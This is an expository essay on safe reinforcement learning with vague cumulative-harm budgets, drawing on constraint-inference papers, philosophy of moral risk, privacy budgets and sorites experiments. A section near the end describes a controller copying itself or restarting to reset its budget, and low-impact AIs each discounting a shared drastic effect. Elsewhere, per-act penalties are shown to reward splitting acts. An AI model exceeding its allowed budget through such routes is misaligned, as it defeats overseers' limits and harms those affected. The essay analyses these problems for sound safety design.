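The solution is to include the total in the state and increase it by the cost of each step. Then 12 July with a total of 349 units is a different state from 12 July with a total of 100, and the policy can pump in one and stop in the other. The total also has to include water taken by any other copy of the controller. Moghimi and Ávila Pires write that Xu and Mannor used accumulated reward in a similar way in 2011. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state instead of the total, and aims to satisfy the constraint in every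 run rather than on average. Its experiments showed that the best policy can depend on the remaining budget, but the method didn't solve the problem of breaches during training.

An even stricter constraint requires the total to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), McMahan and Zhu developed methods for this version and proved that it is computationally hard.

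Adding the running total doesn't keep every run within budget if the constraint is still an average. In the car experiment, the version with an average limit and a running total went over budget slightly more often than the version without the total. It could have used the total to stop in time, but an average limit doesn't require that in every run.

### Learning a limit from safe examples

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the cost and the budget. Earlier work on learning them often started from demonstrations by people who respected the limit. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that all demonstrators obey the same constraints but may have different goals. Its method treats any policy as safe if its average behaviour is a mixture of the demonstrators' average behaviours.

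If one farmer pumps 150 units a season and another 250, the method allows averages from 150 to 250 and forbids 251. The paper proves that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because the true limit might lie exactly at the edge of what the demonstrators did. This is a sensible way to treat a vague threshold, since it relies only on cases that somebody has accepted. But the limit of 250 depends on how much the boldest farmer was willing to pump, and the guarantee again covers only averages. If the method measures only the number of units, a pump alternating between 0 and 500 also passes, because it averages 250.

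*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) argues that judging whole runs leaves an agent too little freedom to choose safe individual actions. This concern is reasonable when some actions are dangerous in themselves. But when harm accumulates, no single action is the dangerous one unless the state includes the total harm so far.

### Labels on whole runs

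Raters may find it easier to judge a season than to demonstrate one. But *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) presents an early method that needs a safe or unsafe label for single actions in particular states. For the pump, raters would have to say whether the 350th unit is safe, and nobody can answer that.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, allow a label to cover a longer segment, or even a whole run. Every step inherits the label of its segment, and the method gives a step a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. If the state doesn't include the running total, these costs can change with the mix of examples even when the raters' standard stays the same. Suppose that raters accept 80 seasons in which 200 units each are pumped and reject 20 seasons of 500.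 Without the total, all units look alike, and 16,000 of the 26,000 belong to accepted seasons, so each gets a cost of 0. With 50 seasons of each kind, only 10,000 of 35,000 units belong to accepted seasons, so each gets a cost of 1.

Chirra and colleagues didn't design their method for cumulative harm. They assume a known budget and ask raters to reject a segment if it contains any unsafe state. They chose this instruction because they expected raters to be less consistent when judging segments by the number of unsafe states.

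Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, come closer to the pump's problem. Their method learns from labels that tell it only whether a run has broken the limit so far, without being given the cost or the budget. It works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened.
2. At each step it outputs a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to that point is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable.
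3. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels.
4. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so multiplying factors becomes adding costs.
5. If the designer wants runs to be acceptable with probability 0.9, the budget is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

An ordinary CMDP method can then train the policy, which also receives the summary of the past.

In the earlier example, approval fell from 84 per cent at 300 units to 16 per cent at 400. A model that learned this curve perfectly would stop the pump at 285 units if the designer chose 0.9, at 233 for 0.99 and at 350 for 0.5. It would assign a cost of about 0.001 to the 250th unit and 0.016 to the 350th, although the 350th does only 1.4 times as much damage. These costs measure how much each unit lowers the chance of approval, not how much it harms the fish. Low and colleagues describe them as useful substitutes,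 not as a recovery of the true costs.

They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which robots and vehicles had to run or circle while respecting limits on speed or position. The simulator produced the labels from an exact budget of 25, checking every 20 steps in eight tasks and every 5 in the others. Averaged over eight training runs, the method's cost was below 25 in all 12 tasks, ranging from 11.3 to 24.7. A simpler method that estimated a cost and a budget directly exceeded 25 in seven tasks, averaging 284.2 in the worst. Even a standard multiplier method that received the true costs exceeded 25 in five. These averages can hide individual runs that went well over. In the experiment with a human rater, the rater judged whether a simulated animal fell over within 150 steps, which is much less vague than whether a season's total is acceptable.

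*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) assigns credit in another way, which requires more detailed labels. An expert marks the first unsafe step of a run, and an algorithm spreads the blame over the steps that led to it. In a sorites series, the expert faces the forced march again and will mark some unit, but that doesn't mean the unit before it was fine.

### Cost and budget share a scale

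Labels on totals can't determine the cost and the budget separately. If the cost of every unit doubles from 1 to 2 and the budget doubles from 350 to 700, the same seasons are within budget. The same holds for any positive factor, so only the ratio of budget to cost can be checked against the labels.

A model of mixed verdicts seems to remove this freedom. A common choice is

P(acceptable) = σ(budget − total cost), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

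The function σ is a smooth link that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If each unit costs 1 and the budget is 350, the predicted approval falls from nearly 100 per cent at 340 units to nearly 0 at 360. If each unit costs 0.034 and the budget is 11.9, approval is about 85 per cent at 300 units and 15 per cent at 400, close to the verdicts in the example. Both versions reach 50 per cent at 350 units. The scale of the costs and budget now reflects how mixed the verdicts are and does not measure anything about the fish.

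Adding the same constant to the budget and to the total cost leaves every prediction unchanged, a further ambiguity that Low and colleagues blame for some of the simpler method's erratic results. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, use this freedom to set the budget to zero. For a season of 100 days and a budget of 350 units, one can subtract 3.5 from each day's cost, so that a day without pumping has a cost of −3.5. The season's total cost is then at or below zero exactly when the pump takes no more than 350 units. This is harmless as long as every season has the same length. But in a season of 200 days, the same daily costs would allow 700 units, and one couldn't detect the mistake from labels on 100-day seasons.

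### Comparisons between runs

Comparisons require even less of raters, who only decide which of two seasons was safer. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that season A seems safer than season B at σ(cost of B − cost of A). But comparisons alone can't locate a budget, because raters might all agree that 300 units are safer than 350, and 350 safer than 400, whether they consider all three acceptable or none. Methods therefore add some absolute judgments. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), for example, combines comparisons with labels that mark whether each run in a sample went over budget.

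Ranking the runs also doesn't show how much worse one is than another. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) lets people sort runs into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and specify how far apart the groups should be. This suits a harm that comes in degrees, though the borders between the groups can be as vague as the original limit.

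Li and colleagues found that the same weakness can make a policy unsafe. In many tasks one accident leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs. A model that mostly learns the order of the runs can underestimate those costs, and therefore the average. The policy then appears to be within budget when it isn't. The safe or unsafe labels normally push the learned cost of an unsafe run above zero. To correct the underestimate, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", which raises that threshold from zero to some positive number δ.

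They compared their method with a plain Bradley–Terry version and with the method of Chirra and colleagues on six simulated robot tasks. The differences were largest in three navigation tasks:

| Task | Budget | Dead zone | Plain Bradley–Terry | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push an object | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

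The figures are average true costs over five training runs. The plain version exceeded every budget in the table. Chirra and colleagues' method stayed far below the budgets, but its reward on the goal task was 5.8, compared with 23.4 with the dead zone.

An initial δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 did too little and 2 made the agent overcautious. Li and colleagues could tell because they knew the true costs, which nobody knows for a vague limit. During training, the method can also adjust δ until the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that raters reject. But the study assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency, so it leaves out borderline cases.

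### Staying within a limit during training

A controller may ruin the river while learning a good policy. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to keep every policy within its limits from the start, using only yes-or-no judgements.

Each run has a hidden harmlessness score, and the policy's average score must stay above a limit. Several raters judge each run, and the method applies the inverse of the link function to the share who call it safe, which gives the run's margin above the limit. If the link is the logistic function σ, 73 per cent approval gives a margin of about 1, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and 50 per cent gives a margin of zero. The method averages these margins over many runs and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. It then adds to the objective a term that falls steeply as this estimated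 margin approaches zero, and takes steps small enough that no update uses more than half of the margin.

The study compared the cautious method with a multiplier method that guarantees policies stay within the limits only on average over training. In a small artificial problem with three limits, 66.6 per cent of the multiplier method's successive policies broke a limit with 64 simulated raters per question, and 68.9 per cent did with eight. None of the cautious method's policies did. The study then trained a small set of parameters attached to a language model with 3 billion parameters. In that test, 43.5 per cent of the multiplier method's policies broke the limit, and none of the cautious method's did. The helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.94 with the multiplier method and to 2.74 with the cautious method.

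These percentages count policies that broke the limit on average, so they aren't comparable with the share of single runs over budget in the car experiment. A policy that stays within the limit on average can still produce harmful runs. The simulated raters also answered according to the link function that the method assumes, and their answers were based on a limit that really existed. The experiments show that the method can find and respect such a limit, but they don't test what happens when none exists.

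### Where the 50 per cent limit comes from

Several of these methods place the limit at the 50 per cent point. Chirra and colleagues count a step as unsafe when its estimated probability of being safe is below one half. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) also uses a cut-off of 0.5, though for forbidden states rather than totals. Li and colleagues' zero budget and Chen and colleagues' zero margin correspond to 50 per cent approval because σ(0) = 0.5.

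For the pump, this gives a limit of 350 units. Approval falls only from 50 per cent at 350 to 49.2 per cent at 351, but the controller switches from pumping to stopping. This can happen even if no rater drew a line there. All of them might accept the tolerance principle and be appalled to learn that their verdicts had produced a rule in which a single unit changes the outcome.

Choosing 50 per cent also involves an unstated moral assumption. If there is a true limit and the model's probability is accurate, 50 per cent is the right cut-off only when stopping too early is exactly as bad as going too far. If going too far is nine times as bad, the pump should continue only while approval is at least 90 per cent, which means stopping at 285. If there is no fact about where the limit lies, there is no error to minimise, and the designer has to justify the cut-off in some other way.

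More ratings make the limit more precise but no less arbitrary. Suppose the engineer knows how steeply approval falls and collects independent verdicts at 350 units. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the estimated 50 per cent point is about 6 units, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6. The range where verdicts are seriously mixed, from 300 to 400 units, does not narrow.

Both mixed verdicts and blurred model predictions can arise without a vague threshold. In the experiments of Low and colleagues, the predicted probabilities were most spread out near the limit, even though the simulator had produced the labels from an exact budget of 25. The spread came from the model's imperfect learning. Studies that ask the same raters more than once could address what else produces mixed labels.

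### Margins, adjustable budgets and soft penalties

A safety margin moves the limit to a place where raters mostly agree. Stopping at 285 instead of 350 lowers the net value of a season on the smoothly declining river by only about 6, a small loss in exchange for protection against a possible collapse. But the size of the margin must be justified separately. The allowance that Chen and colleagues subtract covers estimation error, so the part due to sampling shrinks as they collect more judgements. With enough judgements, the allowance would let the pump approach the 50 per cent point, however divided raters remained there. A margin for vagueness would have to depend on how far raters agree, not on how many there are.

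Li and colleagues tested the simplest kind of margin, a lower training budget, by training the plain Bradley–Terry version on the goal task with budgets of 20, 18, 15 and 10. Lower budgets reduced the true cost, but the trade-off between cost and reward was worse than with the dead zone. They add that a designer who has only labels doesn't know the budget and so can't lower it. The designer could still demand a higher approval rate, as Low and colleagues do with their figure of 0.9.

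Another possibility is to leave the budget open. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one policy on starting budgets drawn at random from 0 to 30, so that its user could choose a budget afterwards without retraining. A farmer could then see what the pump would earn at 250, 300 and 350 units before choosing. The method also handles separate budgets for separate harms. In a harder driving task, a separate allowance of 25 for hazards raised the reward from −0.33 to 2.36, and one for objects set in motion raised it to 6.58. This shows people how much reward they give up for each extra bit of caution, though it doesn't locate a vague threshold. The disadvantage is that users can easily raise an adjustable budget by one unit every season, and each increase will look too small to matter.

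A soft penalty replaces the limit with a deduction from reward that grows as approval falls. Suppose the pump receives a reward of 1 per unit of water and a penalty of *L* multiplied by the share of raters who reject its total. With *L* at 400, the net reward is highest if the pump stops at 274 units. With *L* at 300, it is highest if the pump runs to 600, because once every rater rejects the total, pumping more water adds no penalty. A modest change in *L* therefore determines whether the river survives. To prevent this, the penalty would have to keep growing with the damage.

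Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, found a similar sensitivity when they added a reward learned from many people's preferences to the reward for a new task. Results depended heavily on the relative weight of the two rewards. Results were also worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, because the learned reward then favoured that group's goals as well as the safety standards everyone shared. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that a single penalty added to the rewards of different tasks can't always reproduce a constraint those tasks share.

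Fuzzy methods work with degrees of truth, but applying them to a vague limit can still produce an exact one. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes fuzzy Markov decision processes, in which the states, transitions or rewards can be fuzzy, mainly to handle imprecise probabilities. *Fuz-RL* (2026) uses fuzzy methods in safe reinforcement learning, also to handle uncertainty. One could make the budget itself fuzzy by treating a total of *T* as acceptable to degree (600 − *T*)/500, as before, and as satisfying the farm to degree *T*/600. A common fuzzy rule picks the total that maximizes the lower of the two degrees. Here that total is 327 units, so the pump again has an exact limit, which depends on the two linear functions someone chose for the degrees.

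## Why limits on single acts do not limit the total

A cost budget caps an accumulated total, but many safety rules limit only one act at a time. A permit may allow a pump five units a day, or a controller may refuse any action that carries a risk of 1 per cent or more. Rules like these don't limit the total, because if a rule always allows acts of size *s*, *H*/*s* of them will reach any total *H*.

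At five units a day, the pump passes the collapse point of 412 on day 83 and reaches 600 on day 120. If the river doesn't refill, a stricter limit of one unit a day only postpones the damage. A daily limit protects the river if something else limits the number of days, since five units a day for 20 days is only 100. A shrinking allowance would also work. If the pump may take 50 units on the first day and half the previous day's amount on each later day, the total never reaches 100. But the controller then has to keep track of how long it has been pumping.

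Small risks accumulate too. A hundred independent acts, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, have a combined chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the risks are linked, the combined chance can be much lower, and it stays at 1 per cent if a single faulty valve would make all the acts fail together. The combined chance can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, so a controller that stops before its risks add up to 5 per cent keeps the combined chance below 5 per cent, however the risks are linked.

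Dividing the harm among several agents has the same effect. If six farms share the river and each has a controller that stops at 100 units, every controller stays in the clearly safe range, but the river still loses 600 units.

A limit on the risk of each act can fail badly even when a single controller estimates every risk correctly. Suppose the river collapses at some exact total, equally likely to be any whole number from 101 to 600, and the controller can see whether it has collapsed yet. The controller pumps another unit only if the chance that that unit will cause the collapse is below 1 per cent. After 100 units, the chance is 1 in 500. After *T* units without a collapse, it is 1 in (600 − *T*), which stays below 1 per cent until the total reaches 500. The controller therefore keeps pumping until the total reaches 500 or the river collapses, and the river collapses in 80 per cent of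 seasons. A 1 per cent limit on the risk for the whole season would have stopped the pumping at 105 units.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should act when they aren't sure whether a person is innocent. If any chance of innocence is enough to forbid an act, almost everything is forbidden, but if certainty is required, almost nothing is. The natural compromise is to forbid the act when the probability of innocence is above some threshold.

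*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) retells their example, in which two skiers on separate paths down a mountain are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately and absolutely forbids you to shoot one who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of innocence, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You should then shoot the first skier, and you should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, which exceeds the threshold, so you must not shoot both.

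*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to any view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Suppose a masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary poverty relief, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, each gift is a mistake by itself, but the two together are the best use of the money.

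Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves a general version of this point for theories on which an act's permissibility depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, not on the alternatives. Such a theory can't at once permit some risks, forbid others, cover every act, and treat morally equivalent acts alike, because permitted risks can add up until the series is as risky as a forbidden act. A defender could deny that a series and a single act with the same risk are morally equivalent, but would have to explain the difference.

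The river case is easier than the skier case in one way, because its acts affect one another. Huemer describes a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. Allowing either cut and forbidding the pair is not paradoxical, because each cut changes what the other does. Units of water are more like the wires, since whether the next five are harmless depends on how many are already gone. Shooting one skier, by contrast, gives you no information about the other and has no effect on his guilt.

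### Judging the whole plan

One reply to the skiers case is to apply the threshold to plans. Patrick Hawley proposed ruling out every option, including combinations of acts, whose risk is above the threshold, and then choosing the best of what remains. Under this rule, you may shoot one skier but not both, and the pump stops at 105.

Huemer objects that this would force the courts to close. Suppose a legal system convicts people only when their chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, it will still almost certainly punish somebody innocent, so planning to run such a system is forbidden. It is also unclear whose risks to count. If the risks everyone imposes are added together, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial. If each person counts only their own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need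 to be 99 per cent sure next time, while a new jury needs to be only 95 per cent sure.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) adds a case in which every plan is too risky. Thirty patients need treatment, and each has a 90 per cent chance of responding well to drug A and a 10 per cent chance of responding well to drug B. Each drug harms any patient who doesn't respond well to it. The chance that A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, about 4 per cent, so giving it to everyone carries about a 96 per cent risk of harming somebody. With a threshold of 95 per cent, Hawley's rule forbids this, although A is the better choice for each patient.

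These objections are strong when the risks fall on different people. They are much weaker for the river, because all the farms draw on the same fish, and it seems reasonable that what one farm may take should depend on what the others have taken. The harder problem is deciding where a plan ends. If every season gets a new allowance of 1 per cent, and the risks are independent, 100 careful seasons carry the same 63 per cent chance of disaster as before.

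### Deciding which risks add up

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, keep the threshold but apply it to what each individual can object to. Each skier can object only to the risk that he will be shot while innocent. No single person bears the combined risk, so no one can object to it, and you may shoot both.

For a pump, this gives a separate running total for each river. Water taken from one river adds only to the harm to that river's fish. That seems right, but the original difficulty returns, because many small risks can fall on the same victim. Lee-Stronach imagines a patient with three illnesses, each needing a drug whose risk is just below the threshold. Her combined risk from the three drugs is above it.

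Huemer objects that a limit on each victim's risk can permit an enormous harm if chance selects the victims. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, each with a million inhabitants, that a computer chooses at random. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because the bombing puts nobody's risk above 10 per cent. In the same way, the rule would let a controller drain one of ten rivers chosen at random. A limit on each victim's risk therefore needs a second limit on total harm.

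Tarsney goes further and assesses the risk of each choice separately, never the risk of a combination, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. Jackson and Smith had already raised the case of a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices if he could have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and its risk is above the threshold. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive, because whether the marksman may shoot both depends on whether he could have shot only one.

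Oddly, a limit on single acts makes the total the farm is allowed to pump depend on its valve. If the valve releases one unit at a time, each release carries an acceptable risk, so the farm is allowed to take 500 units. If the valve can release only 500 units or none, the farm is not allowed to open it, even though the effect on the river would be the same.

Tarsney defends his position with a sorites of his own, which shows how hard it is for an absolutist to object anywhere else. It begins with one person who may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is permissible, then:

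1. A thousand people may each take such a risk, with different potential victims.
2. One person may take all thousand risks in the course of a lifetime.
3. She may take them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
4. She may carry out the same thousand choices with a single master button.
5. She may press the master button as a single choice, when there are no separate buttons.
6. She may press it when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
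7. She may press it when she knows their names.

It follows that she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should reject the fifth step. Rejecting the second step would give each person a lifetime "moral risk budget", so one agent could be forbidden a risk that another may take, simply because she had used more of her budget. He finds this implausible. A budget is less strange when it belongs to the thing at risk, such as a river that can lose only so much water, whoever takes it.

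### Dropping the threshold

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of doing some wrong counts against an act with weight *W*, then a probability *p* of doing it counts with weight *p* × *W*. A hundred risks of 1 per cent then count as much as one certainty, whether someone assesses them separately or together.

If the fish in the river with the unknown collapse point are again worth 5,000, each unit of water from 101 to 600 has an expected loss of 10, as calculated before pumping begins. Together, the 500 units have an expected loss of 5,000, the same as the loss from a certain collapse. If each unit is worth 1, the farm should stop at 100. But if a drought raises the value of water to 11 a unit, then by the same calculation the farm should take everything. Anyone who thinks that no harvest could justify destroying the river will reject that conclusion.

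Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate absolutism under risk. In Lee-Stronach's version in *Morality Under Risk*, the value of curing headaches rises towards a ceiling of 10, and saving a life is worth 10. No number of cured headaches can outweigh a life, but a 1 per cent chance of saving one is worth only 0.1, so curing a large number of headaches may outweigh that chance.

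This brings back the question of how to divide up acts. If the count restarts with every donation, giving $1,000 in instalments has more value than giving it all at once, even if both cure the same headaches, a result Lee-Stronach calls embarrassing. If the count never restarts, every headache that anyone has ever cured might reduce the value of curing one today.

Penalties in a controller can have the same fault. Suppose the controller receives a daily penalty equal to the square of the amount pumped that day, divided by 100. Pumping 600 units in one day brings a penalty of 3,600, while pumping five units a day for 120 days brings a total penalty of 30. This trains the controller to replace large acts with small ones. Splitting gives no advantage if the penalty for two amounts together equals the sum of the penalties for each. A penalty based on the running total can also remove the advantage.

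### Privacy budgets

Computer scientists have worked out a system of this kind for statistics about people. Two publications that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. If a company publishes that its 20 employees earn a total of 800,000, and after one leaves publishes that the remaining 19 earn 762,000, anyone can work out that the person who left earned 38,000.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what published results can reveal about any one person. It adds random noise to each answer and measures the loss of privacy with a number, ε. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in whether they include one person's record. A procedure *M* has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

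P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

With ε at 0.1, including someone's record can make any answer at most about 1.105 times as likely, so the probability of each answer is nearly the same whether or not that person is in the database.

The losses add up because probabilities multiply. If one answer can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^0.1, and a second answer with independent noise can do the same, together they can shift the odds by at most e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. This limit comes from the basic composition theorem, and it holds even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

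An agency can therefore set a total budget of 1 and subtract each query's ε from it. A standard method for counting people gives an average error of 1/ε, so the agency could answer one question with an average error of 1, or ten questions with an average error of 10 each, before it has to stop. Later theorems give tighter bounds on the total. A hundred queries with an ε of 0.1 each total 10 by simple addition, but the bound falls to about 6.3 if the agency accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

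The theory also specifies when losses are not added together. If one query uses only records from Ohio and another only records from Texas, and nobody is in both sets, the combined loss is the larger of the two, because each person has been exposed to only one query. This matches the idea of keeping a separate total for each river.

The composition theorem guarantees that the parts of a privacy budget add up to the total, but it does not determine how large the total should be. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau had to protect people's answers while publishing figures accurate enough for drawing voting districts, so it had to judge how much privacy to give up for accuracy. In April 2021 it released test data with a total ε of 12.2. Data users wanted more accuracy, and in June the Bureau settled on 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. In the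 worst case, a total of 19.61 allows one person's record to make a result more than 300 million times as likely, though the actual exposure may be far smaller.

A budget also fails to limit the total if it resets. Jun Tang and colleagues reported in 2017 that Apple's system for collecting data from Mac users allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day and reset the allowance daily, so the possible loss over 30 days was 480.

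### Many copies and one total

Someone has to account for the total taken by all six controllers on the shared river. If the safe budget is 100 units, the simplest arrangement is to give each controller a fixed share of 16. The controllers then never need to communicate, but when a farm doesn't need its full share, the rest goes unused even if another farm could have taken it safely.

A shared meter avoids this waste but brings problems of timing and trust. If the meter reads 99 and all six controllers check it at the same moment, each may take the one remaining unit and bring the total to 105. To prevent this, each controller would have to reserve a unit before pumping it. The farms also have a motive to under-report their pumping, so someone else should probably run the meter.

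Software adds a difficulty that farms don't have, because anyone can copy it. If a controller with 40 units left copies itself and the copy also starts with 40, the two can take 80 in total. To stay within the limit, they would have to divide the original 40. Restarting a controller also must not reset its total.

Building systems that each have little effect on the world does not remove the need to track their total effect. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that if two such systems could each carry out the same drastic task, each can count its own effect as small because the other would have done it anyway.

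The result depends on what the designers compare. Suppose that all six pumps take 100 units and the river collapses at 412.

| Comparison used to measure one pump's impact | Result |
|---|---|
| All six pumps with the other five | The river collapses either way, so the pump has no effect on whether it does |
| This pump alone with no pumps | The river survives either way, so the pump again has no effect |
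| All six pumps with no pumps | The six together cause the collapse |

Only the last comparison shows the harm. To use it, a controller has to know how many other pumps there are and roughly what they will do. It also has to know how much less to take, which the comparison doesn't specify. Equal shares are one answer, but a farmer with twice as many people to feed may reasonably ask for more.

Other methods measure impact one step at a time. Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises each action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. That comparison leaves out water already taken, whether by this controller or another. A single controller's penalties do add up over a season, but it will still pump all 600 units if the reward for each unit is always greater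 than the penalty.

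## Laboratory experiments on judging a gradual series

An engineer who wants raters to help set the pump's limit has to show them seasons in some order, and the order may change their answers. Philosophers use the forced march along a sorites series mainly as a thought experiment, but psychologists have run it with real people, mostly using colours. Other experiments vary the mix of cases that people see, or repeat the same questions a month later.

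Suppose raters give mixed verdicts on seasons between 300 and 400 units. They may be looking for a sharp limit and missing it. Their language may leave those seasons unsettled, so that either verdict is a competent use of "acceptable". Or they may not be paying attention. In their simplest versions, these explanations predict different results:

| | Hidden sharp limit | Unsettled language | Carelessness |
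|---|---|---|---|
| Where verdicts vary | Near the limit | In the borderline zone | Everywhere, even at 100 and 600 units |
| Going up the series or down it | Same average switching point | Switching point can move | Late switching both ways, if bored people keep pressing the same key |
| Ruinous seasons become rare | No change, or fewer rejections | Raters may reject more of the doubtful seasons | No change |
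| Raters may answer "don't know" | More consistent answers | Little improvement | Little improvement |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that vague words are best described by combining unsettled meaning with imperfect knowledge. For example, a rater may be unsure both how many fish were killed in a season and how many are too many.

### Colour series in both directions

Delwin Lindsey, Angela Brown and Diana Raffman showed people shades that changed step by step from blue to green, or from green to blue. People could answer "blue", "green" or, if neither seemed right, "?". Égré reports in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* that they tended to keep their starting answer for longer, so the switch from "blue" to "green" came at a different shade from the switch from "green" to "blue". Psychologists call this hysteresis. Raters who judged the river this way might accept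 everything up to 370 units on the way up and reject everything down to 330 on the way back. They would then accept 350 units on the way up and reject it on the way back, much as we would expect from Williams's rule about earlier verdicts binding later ones.

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for the same effect with coloured squares ranging from green to blue and from yellow to orange, but mainly found the opposite. People stopped using the name of the starting colour early, as if raters began rejecting seasons at 330 units on the way up and began accepting them at 370 on the way down. This happened when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one name, but not when they matched colours. This suggests that the effect comes from applying the word rather than from seeing the shade.

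The two experiments may disagree because Raffman's team offered "?" as an answer and the later study asked people to choose between names, but the reason isn't clear. Both tendencies can also occur together. *D Appendix Chapter 4*, an appendix to a thesis on perception, charts both hysteresis and adaptation, a shift away from what people have just seen, in judgements of one series of gradually changing shapes.

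Carelessness could explain late switching but not early switching, since someone who keeps pressing the same key never changes too soon. The simple hidden-limit account also explains the results poorly, because a fixed limit gives no reason for the average switching point to depend on direction. But people who don't know where the limit is might cautiously stick with their last answer. Égré notes that people might do the same if the middle shades were neither blue nor green, but that neither account explains why they would choose to be cautious. He prefers the view that the middle shades have some features of each colour, and that people rely on the features that favour the colour they started from.

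The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Delia Graff Fara's version of the hidden limit, in which a vague word always has a sharp boundary, but the boundary shifts with the speaker's interests, so the speaker never encounters it. Order effects can't refute a view that allows the boundary to move.

Égré also discusses 15 drawings published by the psychologist G. Fisher in 1967. Each can look like a man's face or like a girl holding a mirror, and the girl becomes slightly easier to see with each card in the series. Fisher showed the cards in random order and asked 200 people what they saw first. The girl was seen first by 29 people on the first card and 193 on the last, and answers were most evenly divided around the seventh. Nobody thinks the seventh card is really a picture of just one or the other, so answers can change gradually along a series, and divide people in the middle,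 without there being a hidden boundary. Égré grants that the comparison with colour is imperfect, because a drawing can flip between two appearances whereas a greenish-blue patch has only one.

Hysteresis doesn't require uncertainty either. Howard Hock and colleagues flashed four dots in diagonal pairs at the corners of an imaginary rectangle. People see these dots as moving either up and down or from side to side. As the rectangle gradually changed shape, people kept seeing the earlier motion for longer than they otherwise would have, though they were never in doubt about which motion they saw. This differs from rating reports of dead fish, where hesitation over a verdict is a large part of what makes a case borderline.

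### Judgements that widen as clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) presented cases in random order and varied how often each kind appeared. In their first study, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, as "blue" or "not blue". Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6 per cent for one group and stayed at half for the other. By the end, the first group was calling mid-range dots "blue" that it had earlier called "not blue", while the other group's standard hardly changed.

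The effect still appeared after a warning that blue dots would become less common, and it was about as large when the change was sudden. In another version, some students were told to judge the same dot the same way each time, and others were also told that the five most consistent people would get $10. The instruction alone didn't reduce the shift, and adding the bonus may have reduced it a little but didn't remove it. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated difference from the group with a constant mix was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus.

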